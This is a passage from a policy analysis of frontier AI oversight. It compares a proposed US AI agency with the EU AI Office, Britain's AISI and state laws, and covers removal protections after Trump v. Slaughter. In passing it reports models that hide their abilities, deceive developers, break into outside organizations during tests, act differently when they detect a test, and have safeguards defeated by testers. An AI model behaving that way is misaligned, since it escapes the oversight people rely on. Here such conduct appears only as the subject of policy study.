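| Models covered | Left open | Those trained with at least 10^25 operations | Those that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks |
| Before release | Possibly a license | Company charter, development plan and approval of each system | Safety testing |

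The department's threshold is a tenth of the one in California's law, so it would cover more models. Warner's definition depends on what a model can do, which is closer to what matters, but a developer may not know whether the law covers a model until someone has tested it.

The Sanders–Casar bill would also ban any system with a "precursor" trait, such as the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors themselves have said today's models can do this. Reason, a libertarian magazine, generally opposes new agencies, but it seems right about the text. The same clause covers models a company uses only internally, which consumer protection law would mostly not cover.

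Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, still wants an AI agency but opposes the bill, arguing that a permanent ban by one country is too broad and would leave the United States behind. He prefers to let developers build more powerful systems once they have shown an independent authority, with high assurance, that they can control them. Such an authority would need better scientists than one that enforced a ban, because it would have to judge the evidence.

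### Testing the gains

Supporters expect a new agency to concentrate expertise. A 2023 post on the Federalist Society's blog accepts that AI has a common core of technical knowledge, but argues that judging its uses takes different knowledge in transportation than in policing or music. The post argues that dozens of agencies already have that knowledge, and that a single agency covering every use of AI would be a "shadow legislator".

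This is a good argument against the kind of agency many people had in mind in 2023, but it is much weaker against one that oversees only frontier models, because most of that agency's work would be technical. Testing whether a model can help make a pathogen, or is hiding its abilities, takes much the same skill whichever industry buys the model. Few people have that skill, and they can check one another's work more easily in one office than across a dozen. But an office inside an existing department can also bring them together, as CAISI has done on a small scale.

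A new agency would also make one body responsible for overseeing frontier AI. The Federal Reserve could neglect mortgage lending for so long partly because most people judged it on inflation and the banks. An AI agency that missed a dangerous model could not point to its record in other areas.

The disadvantage is that one hostile appointee can disable the whole system, as the acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) tried to do in 2025. A five-member commission would make that harder, as would leaving some enforcement to the states.

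The third claimed gain is a mission written specifically for the danger. The CFPB seems to support this claim, though a clear instruction from Congress may have mattered as much as the new agency. In January 2013, two and a half years after its 2010 founding law, the CFPB issued a broad rule requiring mortgage lenders to check that borrowers could repay. The Fed had taken 14 years to issue a narrower one. But the founding law ordered the new rule and set a deadline, and the Fed had already published a draft before handing over the work.

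### How long an agency takes to open

Montgomery warned that a new regulator would take years to create. Past agencies have varied greatly in how long they took to set up. The table gives dates for the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the CFPB and the California Privacy Protection Agency, with the months since the founding decision in brackets.

| Agency | Founding decision | First head | First major rule | First enforcement action |
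|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | July 1970, plan sent to Congress | December 1970 (5) | April 1971 (10) | December 1970 (5) |
| CFPB | July 2010, law signed | January 2012 (17) | January 2012 (18) | July 2012 (24) |
| California Privacy Protection Agency | November 2020, voters approved it | October 2021 (11) | March 2023 (29) | November 2024 (48) |

The EPA acted quickly because President Nixon assembled it from parts of existing departments, with more than 5,000 staff already at work. In its second week it gave Atlanta, Cleveland and Detroit six months to stop polluting their rivers. The CFPB also inherited staff and rules, but Senate Republicans refused to confirm any director until Congress weakened the bureau. President Obama therefore appointed one during what he considered a Senate recess.

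California's privacy agency had to hire almost all of its staff. It missed the legal deadline for its main rules by nearly nine months. It issued its first penalties in November 2024, against data brokers that had failed to register under a separate law, and did not fine a company under its main privacy law until March 2025. Californians had some protection in the meantime, because the state's attorney general could enforce the older privacy law and obtained $1.2 million from the cosmetics chain Sephora in 2022.

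Three agencies are too few to give a meaningful average, but their histories suggest that a new AI agency would open much faster if it took over CAISI's staff and testing agreements. It would still have to recruit most of its people, because CAISI is tiny. Sunstein suggests that the commission might have to report on AI's dangers within 90 days of its creation, but none of the three agencies had a permanent head within 90 days of the founding decision.

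Delay is also a bigger problem in a fast-moving field. Reason cites an estimate by the testing organization METR that Anthropic's models were recently improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. An agency that took two years to write its first rule could end up with a rule designed for outdated models.

The Sanders–Casar bill deals with this by pausing advanced AI development immediately. The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). A slow start would then hurt the companies, which would give them a strong reason to want the department open. But a few senators who wanted a longer pause could delay the appointment of the department's leaders or its budget, and few agencies are ever fully staffed. If the department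 followed the timetables of the CFPB and the California agency, the pause would last at least one and a half to two and a half years.

A less drastic solution is to give an existing body temporary powers until the new agency is ready, as California in effect did. That body would need some staff who understood AI, and might resist giving them up later.

### Pay, overlap and capture

The normal federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that, and in 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Federal conflict-of-interest rules are another obstacle to hiring, since officials generally can't work on matters that affect a company whose shares they own. Researchers with savings in a private AI company's shares may not be able to sell those shares easily.

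Any department overseeing AI would face this problem, so it is hardly an argument against a new agency in particular. Congress already lets financial regulators such as the CFPB pay above the normal scale, and could let any agency do the same for AI testers. A new agency might even find recruitment easier, because some researchers will accept less money for work they consider important. CAISI attracted such people despite its small budget, but it couldn't keep them once the White House began to intervene.

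A more specific drawback is duplicated work. In the discussion TechTarget reported, Lee Tiedrich of Duke University suggested that agencies first review what they could already do about AI, so that Congress could see the gaps before filling them. By 2026 some gaps were clear. No federal agency was required to test frontier models, and nobody had a power designed for stopping a dangerous one. A new agency that did these two jobs would duplicate little beyond CAISI's work.

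A new agency would overlap more with existing regulators if it also regulated products. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic tool built on a frontier model, and the tool gives dangerous advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knows how to judge a medical device, while the AI agency would know more about why the model failed. Congress could leave the device to the FDA and the model to the AI agency, and require them to share test results, but they would still argue about some cases. Without a clear boundary, a new agency might spend its time on the everyday failures of AI products, which are more frequent and visible than catastrophic risks.

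The Federalist Society post also warns of regulatory capture. Established companies would help design the first rules and could use them to raise smaller rivals' costs. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, is a good precedent for this fear. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic service, and it granted none of them.

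The board could protect the established airlines because it decided who could enter the market. An agency that only tested models, received reports and issued emergency orders would have fewer ways to keep competitors out. The risk is therefore greater for Altman's 2023 license or the Sanders–Casar charter than for the core powers on Sunstein's list. The risk also doesn't depend much on whether the licensing body is new, since a Commerce Department office that licensed the same few companies would face much the same pressure.

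### A new agency gets a founding mission too

Mission filtering affects new agencies as well as old ones. A new agency hires its first staff, writes its first manuals and chooses its first measures of success for a purpose, usually to prevent whatever persuaded the legislature to act.

The Transportation Security Administration shows how quickly this can happen. Congress created it in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, and made it responsible for security in every form of transport. Within a year it had hired more than 50,000 people to screen air passengers. In 2004 the commission that investigated the attacks found that over 90 percent of the agency's budget went to aviation, "to fight the last war". The agency was partly following the law, since Congress had ordered the airport screening and set deadlines for it, but railways and ports still got little from the agency.

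An AI agency created after a large cyberattack would probably hire security engineers first and measure its success in flaws found and attacks stopped. It might do that work very well but pay little attention to biological weapons or to models that deceive their developers. Separate reports on each kind of catastrophic risk would help, especially if each risk also had its own team and budget. This structure would be easier to set up in a new agency than in an old one, because nobody would have to give up an established position.

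The agencies proposed in 2026 would start with different priorities. A department that began by enforcing a ban on superintelligence would attract staff who believed in the ban, and they might be slow to accept evidence that a powerful model was safe. Sunstein would generally have the commission weigh costs and benefits when it makes rules, which could attract more economists and lawyers, who might struggle with a danger that nobody can put a monetary value on.

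### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

A safety agency can also go wrong by preventing too much. The public will know if it approves something that later kills people, but probably nobody will blame it for delaying something that would have saved lives. Officials judged by accidents therefore have a reason to be too cautious. The usual example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Congress created in 1974 to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion.

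The NRC's critics point out that no reactor went from a first license application to commercial operation under the commission until 2023, almost half a century after it opened. They also complain that its reviews are slow and expensive. NuScale spent about $500 million and two million hours of labor preparing an application for its small reactor. The NRC recovers most of its budget from the industry and charges applicants around $300 an hour, so they pay for much of the delay themselves. A reactor that never opens can't cause an accident, but if a coal plant runs in its place, the added air pollution causes deaths that don't appear in the NRC's record.

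The commission's defenders reply that economic conditions caused most of the industry's decline. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975, the NRC's first year. Demand for electricity had slowed after the oil crisis, and high interest rates made large projects very expensive. Orders fell too early for the NRC to have caused the drop, although its predecessor had already tightened many rules.

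The reactor that opened in 2023 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia also supports the NRC's defenders. Its owners applied for the license in 2008 and received it in 2012, so the NRC took four of the 15 years between application and opening. Construction problems and the main contractor's bankruptcy account for much of the rest. NuScale's plan for its first power station failed after the NRC had approved the design, because the expected price of the electricity rose too far.

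Others think the NRC is too lenient. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection, which an agency obsessed with accidents wouldn't have done. The NRC's inspector general concluded that it agreed to the delay largely to spare the company money.

The NRC is therefore fair evidence that a specialized safety agency can make new projects slow and expensive, but weak evidence that it stopped the growth of nuclear power. The agency's caution also may not have come from its mission. The law requires the NRC to ensure "adequate protection" of the public, and in 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency may not consider cost when deciding what that means. Officials who ignored the benefits of a cheaper reactor design at that stage were doing what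 the statute required.

A new AI agency would also find it harder than a nuclear regulator to judge how much caution makes sense. Nuclear regulators can estimate risks from decades of operating data and well-understood physics, and an AI agency would have neither. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model a year earlier would save 2,000 lives through faster medical research but carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected loss from an attack is 100 lives, so an agency that thought only about the attack would be wrong to delay the release. If the attack could kill 10 million people, the expected loss would be 10,000 lives, and the same delay would be right. The agency would have to decide how to act when experts disagree by a factor of 100 about figures like these.

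## What have governments that already assigned the job learned?

By December 2026 the European Union, Britain, Spain and several American states had each given some part of AI oversight to a particular body, but none had a separate agency with legal power over the most capable models.

| Body | Position in government | Powers over frontier developers | Action by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Inside the European Commission's digital department | Demand information, test models, restrict or withdraw them, seek fines | Formal requests for information since August 2026 |
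| Spain's AI supervision agency (AESIA) | Attached to the digital ministry | None | Guidance on other uses of AI |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Inside the science and technology department | None | Tests models with developers' consent |
| California | Emergency services office and attorney general | Collect reports; seek fines | Law in force since January 2026 |
| New York | Office inside the Department of Financial Services | Write rules and collect reports; the attorney general seeks fines | Law starts on 1 January 2027 |

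### What the EU AI Office can do

The EU's AI Act puts general-purpose models in two tiers. Every developer must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists these risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

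These duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the office would normally use in order. It can first demand documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer must give access, including to source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model or take it off the European market.

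The developer can avoid the last step by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. The Commission can also impose a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the Commission acts for the whole EU, a developer can't escape a fine by arguing that the wrong country's authority imposed it, as OpenAI did in Rome.

On paper, this is far more than any other overseer of frontier AI has. But the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the office's first tool of choice, with the formal powers kept for cases where talking is not enough.

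Before August, the office couldn't always get access to a model just by talking to its developer. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) reports that the office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a Commission spokesperson said the office would ensure it had access, if needed, once its powers began. Anthropic later offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

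### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the office had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Other leading developers got no such request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Separately, the office asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

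In October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic over a model that had gained access to three outside organizations during tests (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient.

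On 9 October the office's scientific panel of 60 independent experts held a special meeting on loss of control. In November the Commission sent both companies more questions (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

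The office began with model theft and escaped agents, which suggests only weakly that it sees its mandate as more than economic growth, because the break-ins had been in the news all summer and almost any regulator would have asked about them. Close scrutiny of a danger that had not yet produced a scandal, such as AI help with biological weapons, would be stronger evidence.

The inquiry also has a legal weakness. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers these incidents. The Commission can respond that the Act also requires developers in the upper tier to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. Both readings are plausible, and only the EU's courts can settle the question. If the lawyers are right, the strongest law on frontier AI has much the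 same gap as American consumer protection law, which is hard to apply to models that are not yet on sale.

By late November, every publicly reported step against a frontier developer was a request for information. In an open letter, several research and advocacy groups urged EU leaders to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and market bans. They were particularly worried that the law's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. That seems a fair criticism of the first four months, because a request for documents produces more declarations. But it is too early to call the office timid, since the Commission's enforcement of its rules for large online platforms also produced investigations but no fines in the first year.

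### Who does the work in Brussels

Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament in 2026 that the European Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández adds in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Next Web reported in July that the unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people. If the unit divided its staff equally among biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation, nine people would track each danger across every leading developer.

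More staff are coming, though reports differ on when. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, says an expansion of 38 people is already under way. Politis, in *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, counts 71 people across the safety and compliance units and expects about 40 more posts during 2027. Pour Demain, a think tank that signed the open letter, has recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

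The staff's cybersecurity backgrounds may matter as much as their number. Just as the US Forest Service's foresters favored timber, an AI safety unit full of security specialists may give priority to computer break-ins over other risks, and it may need to deliberately recruit biologists. It can also buy expertise. In 2025 the Commission sought contractors, for about €9 million, to help it evaluate dangerous capabilities, including those involving biological and chemical weapons.

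### The office's other job

The European Commission created the AI Office in January 2024 to enforce the AI Act and to help Europe's AI industry. Its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) requires the office to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and to contribute to the EU's competitiveness. Only two of the office's six units deal with regulation and safety, according to the Commission's *European AI Office*. The others work on areas such as robotics, innovation and AI in health.

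Roberto Viola, who ran the host department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), defended the combination as a way "to always look at the two sides of the coin". According to Greenacre (2024), in *European Commission launches artificial intelligence office to enforce new rules*, he also argued on practical grounds that the office could draw on the department's algorithm experts, who already enforced the EU's laws on online platforms, and on its supercomputing branch.

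The office still has competing mandates. It has to follow DG CONNECT's annual management plan, and its officials came from that department's existing staff. Its operating money comes from the AI part of the Digital Europe Programme, which exists largely to spread the use of AI, so money spent on testing models for dangerous abilities can't be used to help companies adopt them. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) calls the office a "quasi-agency" because it has some freedom in practice but no legal independence.

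The conflict Carrigan warned about, between supporting and restraining the same firms, applies much more to the office's dealings with Mistral, the leading French developer, than to those with OpenAI or Anthropic. The Commission's industrial aims could make it lenient toward European companies and harsh toward American ones. Washington, which has threatened sanctions against EU officials who enforce digital rules, is pressing for the opposite. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, worries about bias in both directions. Comparing how the office treats Mistral and its American rivals would be a good test, but outsiders can't do this yet because the Commission has not named the companies it questioned about security.

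In 2025, Bruegel argued in *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* that the Commission could not be both a political body and a credible watchdog. Bruegel (2026) later recommended an independent agency for the law on online platforms but found that separation might currently be unsuitable for the AI Act. According to Euronews (2026), Kai Zenner, who runs a German MEP's office, and the analyst Maria Koomen have proposed moving all of this work out of the Commission to a Digital Enforcement Agency, because more than 300 EU and national bodies now share the enforcement of three digital laws.

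There is only weak evidence that industrial policy will crowd out safety. In 2026 the EU loosened the AI Act to help business, but it kept the original date for the rules on frontier models. The European Parliament voted 423 to 57 to postpone duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment software, until December 2027 and in some cases August 2028.

Everyday work may be a bigger threat to the office's attention to catastrophic risks. The same reform made the office responsible for many products whose maker also developed the underlying model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms. It now has to deal with unlabeled deepfakes and, since 2 December, a new ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, and it has opened a complaint channel for the public. These cases are serious, but like the complaints that occupy data protection authorities, they could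 crowd out less visible work.

### A specialized agency in Spain

Spain created AESIA, the first agency in the EU devoted to supervising AI, in August 2023, before the AI Act became law. The agency is based in the northwestern city of A Coruña and reports to the ministry for digital transformation, which also promotes AI.

The Spanish agency's best-known work so far helps companies obey the law. Spain ran a trial that applied the AI Act's requirements to 12 high-risk AI systems under official supervision, and in December 2025 the agency published 16 practical guides that drew on the results. A small company would probably benefit more from this help than from an early fine.

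However, Spain's experience offers almost no evidence about catastrophic risk, because EU law leaves general-purpose models to the Commission. A specialized AI agency can therefore lack authority over the models that matter most here. Spain's government also took a year and a half after founding the agency to approve a draft law on fines and the division of tasks, in March 2025, and the draft still needed parliament's approval.

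### What Britain's regulators planned to do

Britain tried a network of existing regulators and a specialized testing body at the same time. In February 2024 ministers asked the main regulators to publish their approach to AI by the end of April. The regulators were to apply five general principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way for people to challenge decisions. They shared £10 million to build their expertise but got no new powers.

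| Regulator | What its 2024 plan mainly covered | Closest approach to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (communications) | Fake media, personalized content, security of networks | AI that writes malware or finds weaknesses in networks |
| Information Commissioner's Office (personal data) | Training data, biometrics, children's privacy | None in particular |
| Financial Conduct Authority (financial firms' conduct) | Fair treatment of customers, managers' responsibility | Resilience of financial services |
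| Bank of England (banks and financial stability) | Models used by banks, reliance on outside suppliers | AI that destabilizes the financial system |
| Health and Safety Executive (workplaces) | Machinery and risk assessments at work | Accidents at industrial sites |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (medical products) | AI in medical devices | None in particular |

The Competition and Markets Authority planned to keep studying whether a few companies would control the market. None of these seven regulators took responsibility for preventing a frontier model from enabling a mass-casualty attack or escaping its developer's control. Ofcom came closest, because attackers could use AI against the phone and internet companies it regulates.

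Each regulator's plan focused on its own subject because ministers had asked what AI meant for its existing responsibilities, so the plans are not evidence of mission filtering. They do show that even many sector regulators together do not provide oversight of the models themselves. The British government seems to have understood this, since it had already given that job to AISI.

### Influence without power

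AISI began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million, ten times what the regulators later shared. It now spends about £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. It can pay more than the normal civil service scale and recruited researchers from leading AI companies within months. The EU's office has had more trouble hiring, as Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes, although it too has attracted some strong technical people.

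Developers let AISI test their models even though no law requires it. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI reported finding ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. It also reported progress, since its experts needed about 10 minutes to defeat one model's protection against biological misuse but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. AISI's advice probably accounts for some of that improvement, but the developers were also working on the problem themselves, so nobody can say how much.

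AISI's success suggests that oversight does not have to start with legal powers. AISI could not demand anything from developers, but it was testing major models while the AI Office was struggling to get access to Mythos. Developers had reasons to let AISI in: its staff were good enough to find problems that the companies had missed, it could not fine anyone for those problems, and the British government has access to secret information about weapons and cyber threats.

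The arrangement's weakness is that a developer can change its mind. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its international safety commitments by the way it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Time magazine reported that the company had given AISI the model only after making it public. AISI could do nothing about it. A tester that depends on companies' cooperation also has a reason to avoid publishing anything that would annoy them.

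AISI's host department, like the US Commerce Department, has a mission to promote growth. In February 2025 ministers changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day the government announced a partnership with Anthropic to use AI in public services, and it signed a similar agreement with OpenAI that July. The department is therefore seeking partnerships with companies whose models its institute tests, though this has not visibly weakened the testing so far. The name change focused AISI on serious dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, whereas CAISI, the American office, lost its leaders and its freedom to publish because of how the Trump administration treated it. The two offices have similar tasks and places in government, so political support seems to explain the difference better than the choice of host.

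The obvious next step would be a law guaranteeing AISI's access. The Labour government promised in July 2024 to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it had not passed such a law by December 2026. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026, but in late November Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. Supporters of a bill can cite Gemini 2.5 Pro. Parliament could give AISI the right to see models and leave fines to another body, so that companies would have less reason to be guarded with AISI's testers.

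### California's first year

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives risk summaries from developers and incident reports from both developers and the public. Developers usually have 15 days to report an incident, but they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

An emergency service will probably be good at the urgent part of the job, because that is its mission. Its staff have much less reason to be good at reading a quarterly summary and noticing that a developer's method for measuring deception makes no sense. There is no evidence yet of how well the office has done either part. The law requires it to publish an anonymized summary of the incidents every year, starting in 2027.

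The law defines a loss of control so narrowly that the office could receive few reports even in a year with several alarming break-ins. A low count would then result from the legal definition and wouldn't be evidence of how well the office works.

Judging by its founding mission, the attorney general's office will probably prefer to pursue breaches that a lawyer can prove, such as a late report or a broken promise. In an early complaint of this kind, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required. OpenAI said it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

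The dispute was about whether the safeguards applied to any model with high cyber capability or only to one that could also act on its own for long periods. A prosecutor can argue about what that sentence means without knowing how dangerous the model is. But a developer can rewrite the sentence, and no Californian body has the job of testing whether the new version is safe.

### New York and Illinois

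New York's legislature originally chose an arrangement closer to California's. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 would have sent incident reports to the attorney general and the state's homeland security and emergency services division. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that created the new office inside the Department of Financial Services instead.

Although the department regulates financial companies, it has experience relevant to AI oversight. Since 2017 it has required banks and insurers to report serious cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, the same limit the RAISE Act sets for AI developers. In October 2024 it told financial companies how to deal with criminals who use AI for fraud and hacking. Its examiners routinely request companies' records and check whether managers follow their own rules.

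That history suggests the office will be strong on cybersecurity, paperwork and the responsibilities of named executives, and weaker on biology and on models that behave differently when they detect a test. This prediction is untested because the law is not yet in force. The first useful evidence will be the professions of the people the office hires and the subjects of its detailed rules, which should be known well before it issues any fine.

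Illinois lawmakers passed their frontier safety bill in 2026, so it has no enforcement record yet. New York's office is about to open and California's first summaries are due, so 2027 should be the first year when anyone can compare how different state agencies handle the same few developers. The comparison will need care because the developers will probably send every state the same report.

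## Could an overseer be independent of both politicians and companies?

A president can't dismiss the state officials who oversee AI in California or New York. Federal overseers are much more exposed to political pressure, as the White House's treatment of CAISI showed. An overseer outside government would escape some of it, but would still need money and experts, and the AI industry has most of both.

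### How commissioners lost their protection

For most of the past century, Congress shielded some federal agencies by limiting the president's grounds for dismissing their leaders. The model was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had five commissioners with staggered seven-year terms. No more than three could belong to one party, and the president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court approved this arrangement in Humphrey's Executor in 1935, after President Franklin Roosevelt fired a conservative commissioner. The justices reasoned that the FTC acted partly like a legislature and partly like a court, so its commissioners weren't using the president's executive power.

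The U.S. Supreme Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. President Donald Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and the FTC's other Democratic commissioner in March 2025 without accusing them of misconduct. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to remove the officials who use it. The FTC writes rules with the force of law, decides cases against companies itself and sues companies in federal court. Roberts counted all three as executive power. The president could therefore also dismiss at will the members of an AI commission with the powers that Sunstein proposed.

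The ruling formally covers only the FTC. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions without cause.

| Officials | Protection before the ruling | Protection now |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of departments such as Commerce | None | None |
| FTC commissioners | Dismissal only for cause | None |
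| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) members | None in the statute, though courts assumed it | Almost certainly none |
| Members of similar commissions | Usually dismissal only for cause | Probably none |
| Federal Reserve governors | Dismissal only for cause | Dismissal only for cause |
| Judges of the Tax Court | Dismissal only for cause | Undecided |
| Officials whom agency heads appoint | Varies | Undecided |

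The Court upheld the Federal Reserve's protection on the same day, in Trump v. Cook. The law firm Jones Day (2026) calls this a narrow exception based on a historical tradition of independent monetary policy. Putting an AI office inside the Fed would probably not give it the same protection, because the Court made the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removable at will in 2020, even though the bureau sits inside the Fed.

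Roberts left more room for bodies that hold no executive power. He accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and cited an older case that treated investigating and informing as aids to lawmaking. GAO, Congress's audit office, works roughly this way. So Congress could probably set up an AI testing office in the legislative branch whose leaders the president could not dismiss or silence.

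Such an office couldn't fine a developer or block a release. It might not be able to force a company to hand over a model either, because Roberts wrote that an agency uses executive power when it carries out a law against private parties. It would also depend on the executive branch for secret information about weapons.

### What a commission can still offer

The ruling weakens a major argument for a new AI commission, which is that its members could resist a president who wanted them to ignore a dangerous model. It weakens the case for using an existing commission just as much. If Congress gave oversight of frontier AI to the FTC or the SEC, the president could dismiss those commissioners too, as he can the head of the Commerce Department.

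The old protection was less valuable than it sounds. In a concurring opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch describes William Humphrey, the commissioner Roosevelt fired, as a failed Senate candidate with close ties to lumber interests that an FTC investigation had embarrassed. The law shielded Humphrey from the president but did nothing to keep him independent of industry. The SEC operated independently for decades without any such protection in its statute, largely because presidents respected the custom.

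Roberts also argued that under presidential control, voters know whom to blame when an agency goes wrong, because one elected person is responsible for it. This works best for decisions that voters can see, because they can hardly blame a president for ignoring a test result that the administration has kept secret.

Congress still has some ways to limit a president's influence. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present before a commission can act, or a supermajority vote so that at least one minority-party member must agree. The Senate can also refuse to confirm a nominee. Although these measures can stop a commission from abusing its powers, they can't force it to use them.

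That is a serious limitation for frontier AI, because an overseer that neglects its job may be as dangerous as one that abuses its power. A quorum requirement can even help a president who wants the overseer to do nothing. The National Labor Relations Board couldn't decide cases for most of 2025 because Trump had dismissed a member and left it short of a quorum.

Gorsuch also warns that Congress can give an agency a power by a simple majority but may need two-thirds of both chambers to take it back, because a president who wants to keep the power can veto the repeal. This applies to any new AI law, so Congress could give emergency powers over AI an expiry date, after which they would lapse unless it voted to renew them.

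### Independent standards on the accounting model

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, draws a stronger conclusion from the ruling. He argues that any federal AI regulator would ultimately answer to an official whom the president could fire. His article, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026), appeared three days after Trump posted on 14 September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Gadinis's conclusion is slightly too broad, because Roberts left room for bodies without executive power, but it is true of any federal agency that could give orders to developers.

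Gadinis thinks the companies have already built much of what a regulator would demand. They publish safety frameworks and let outsiders test some models before release. Microsoft's internal reviewers have handled more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI since 2019, and they once refused to allow live facial recognition on police body cameras. But outsiders have no independent proof that the companies follow their own procedures. Gadinis cites OpenAI's nonprofit board, which was meant to check the chief executive and failed when it tried. In Gadinis's view, oversight still lacks a written standard and a corps of auditors to verify that each company meets it.

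The model for such an overseer is the board that sets international accounting standards. In 1973 professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write the standards, and for 25 years it ran somewhat like a club. The SEC refused to recognize its rules unless it changed. In 2001 a board replaced the committee. The board's full-time members had to leave their firms, and a separate foundation paid their salaries. In 2009 a group of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained a veto over appointments to the board but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

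One objection is that standards do nothing unless someone makes companies follow them. In accounting, governments enforce them. American law requires companies that sell shares to the public to file audited accounts, and the SEC can take them to court if the accounts are false. Even the London committee reformed itself to get something it wanted from a government agency.

Accounting also shows what can happen when auditors depend on their clients. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts while earning large fees from the company. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect auditors and giving its members two layers of protection from dismissal. The Supreme Court struck down that arrangement in 2010. The profession that Gadinis wants to copy thus ended up needing a public enforcer, and the ruling gave the president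 more control over it.

Gadinis's proposal still has an advantage over an ordinary agency, because a president who disliked a public standard would have to reject it openly, whereas an agency head could quietly weaken an internal one. Enforcement also needn't be federal. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* notes that Illinois was the first to require annual outside audits of large AI models. A state could require those audits to follow an independent standard, and its attorney general, who doesn't work for the president, could enforce the requirement. Brookings favors a federal license that depends on passing an audit. That would be easier to enforce, but it would return the final decision to a federal official.

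An article in Lawfare describes another possibility, in which developers volunteer for audits in exchange for limits on their legal liability. Courts could then decide whether a company had earned the protection, and the president can't dismiss federal judges. But a company confident that nobody could trace a disaster to its model would have little reason to volunteer.

### How FINRA works

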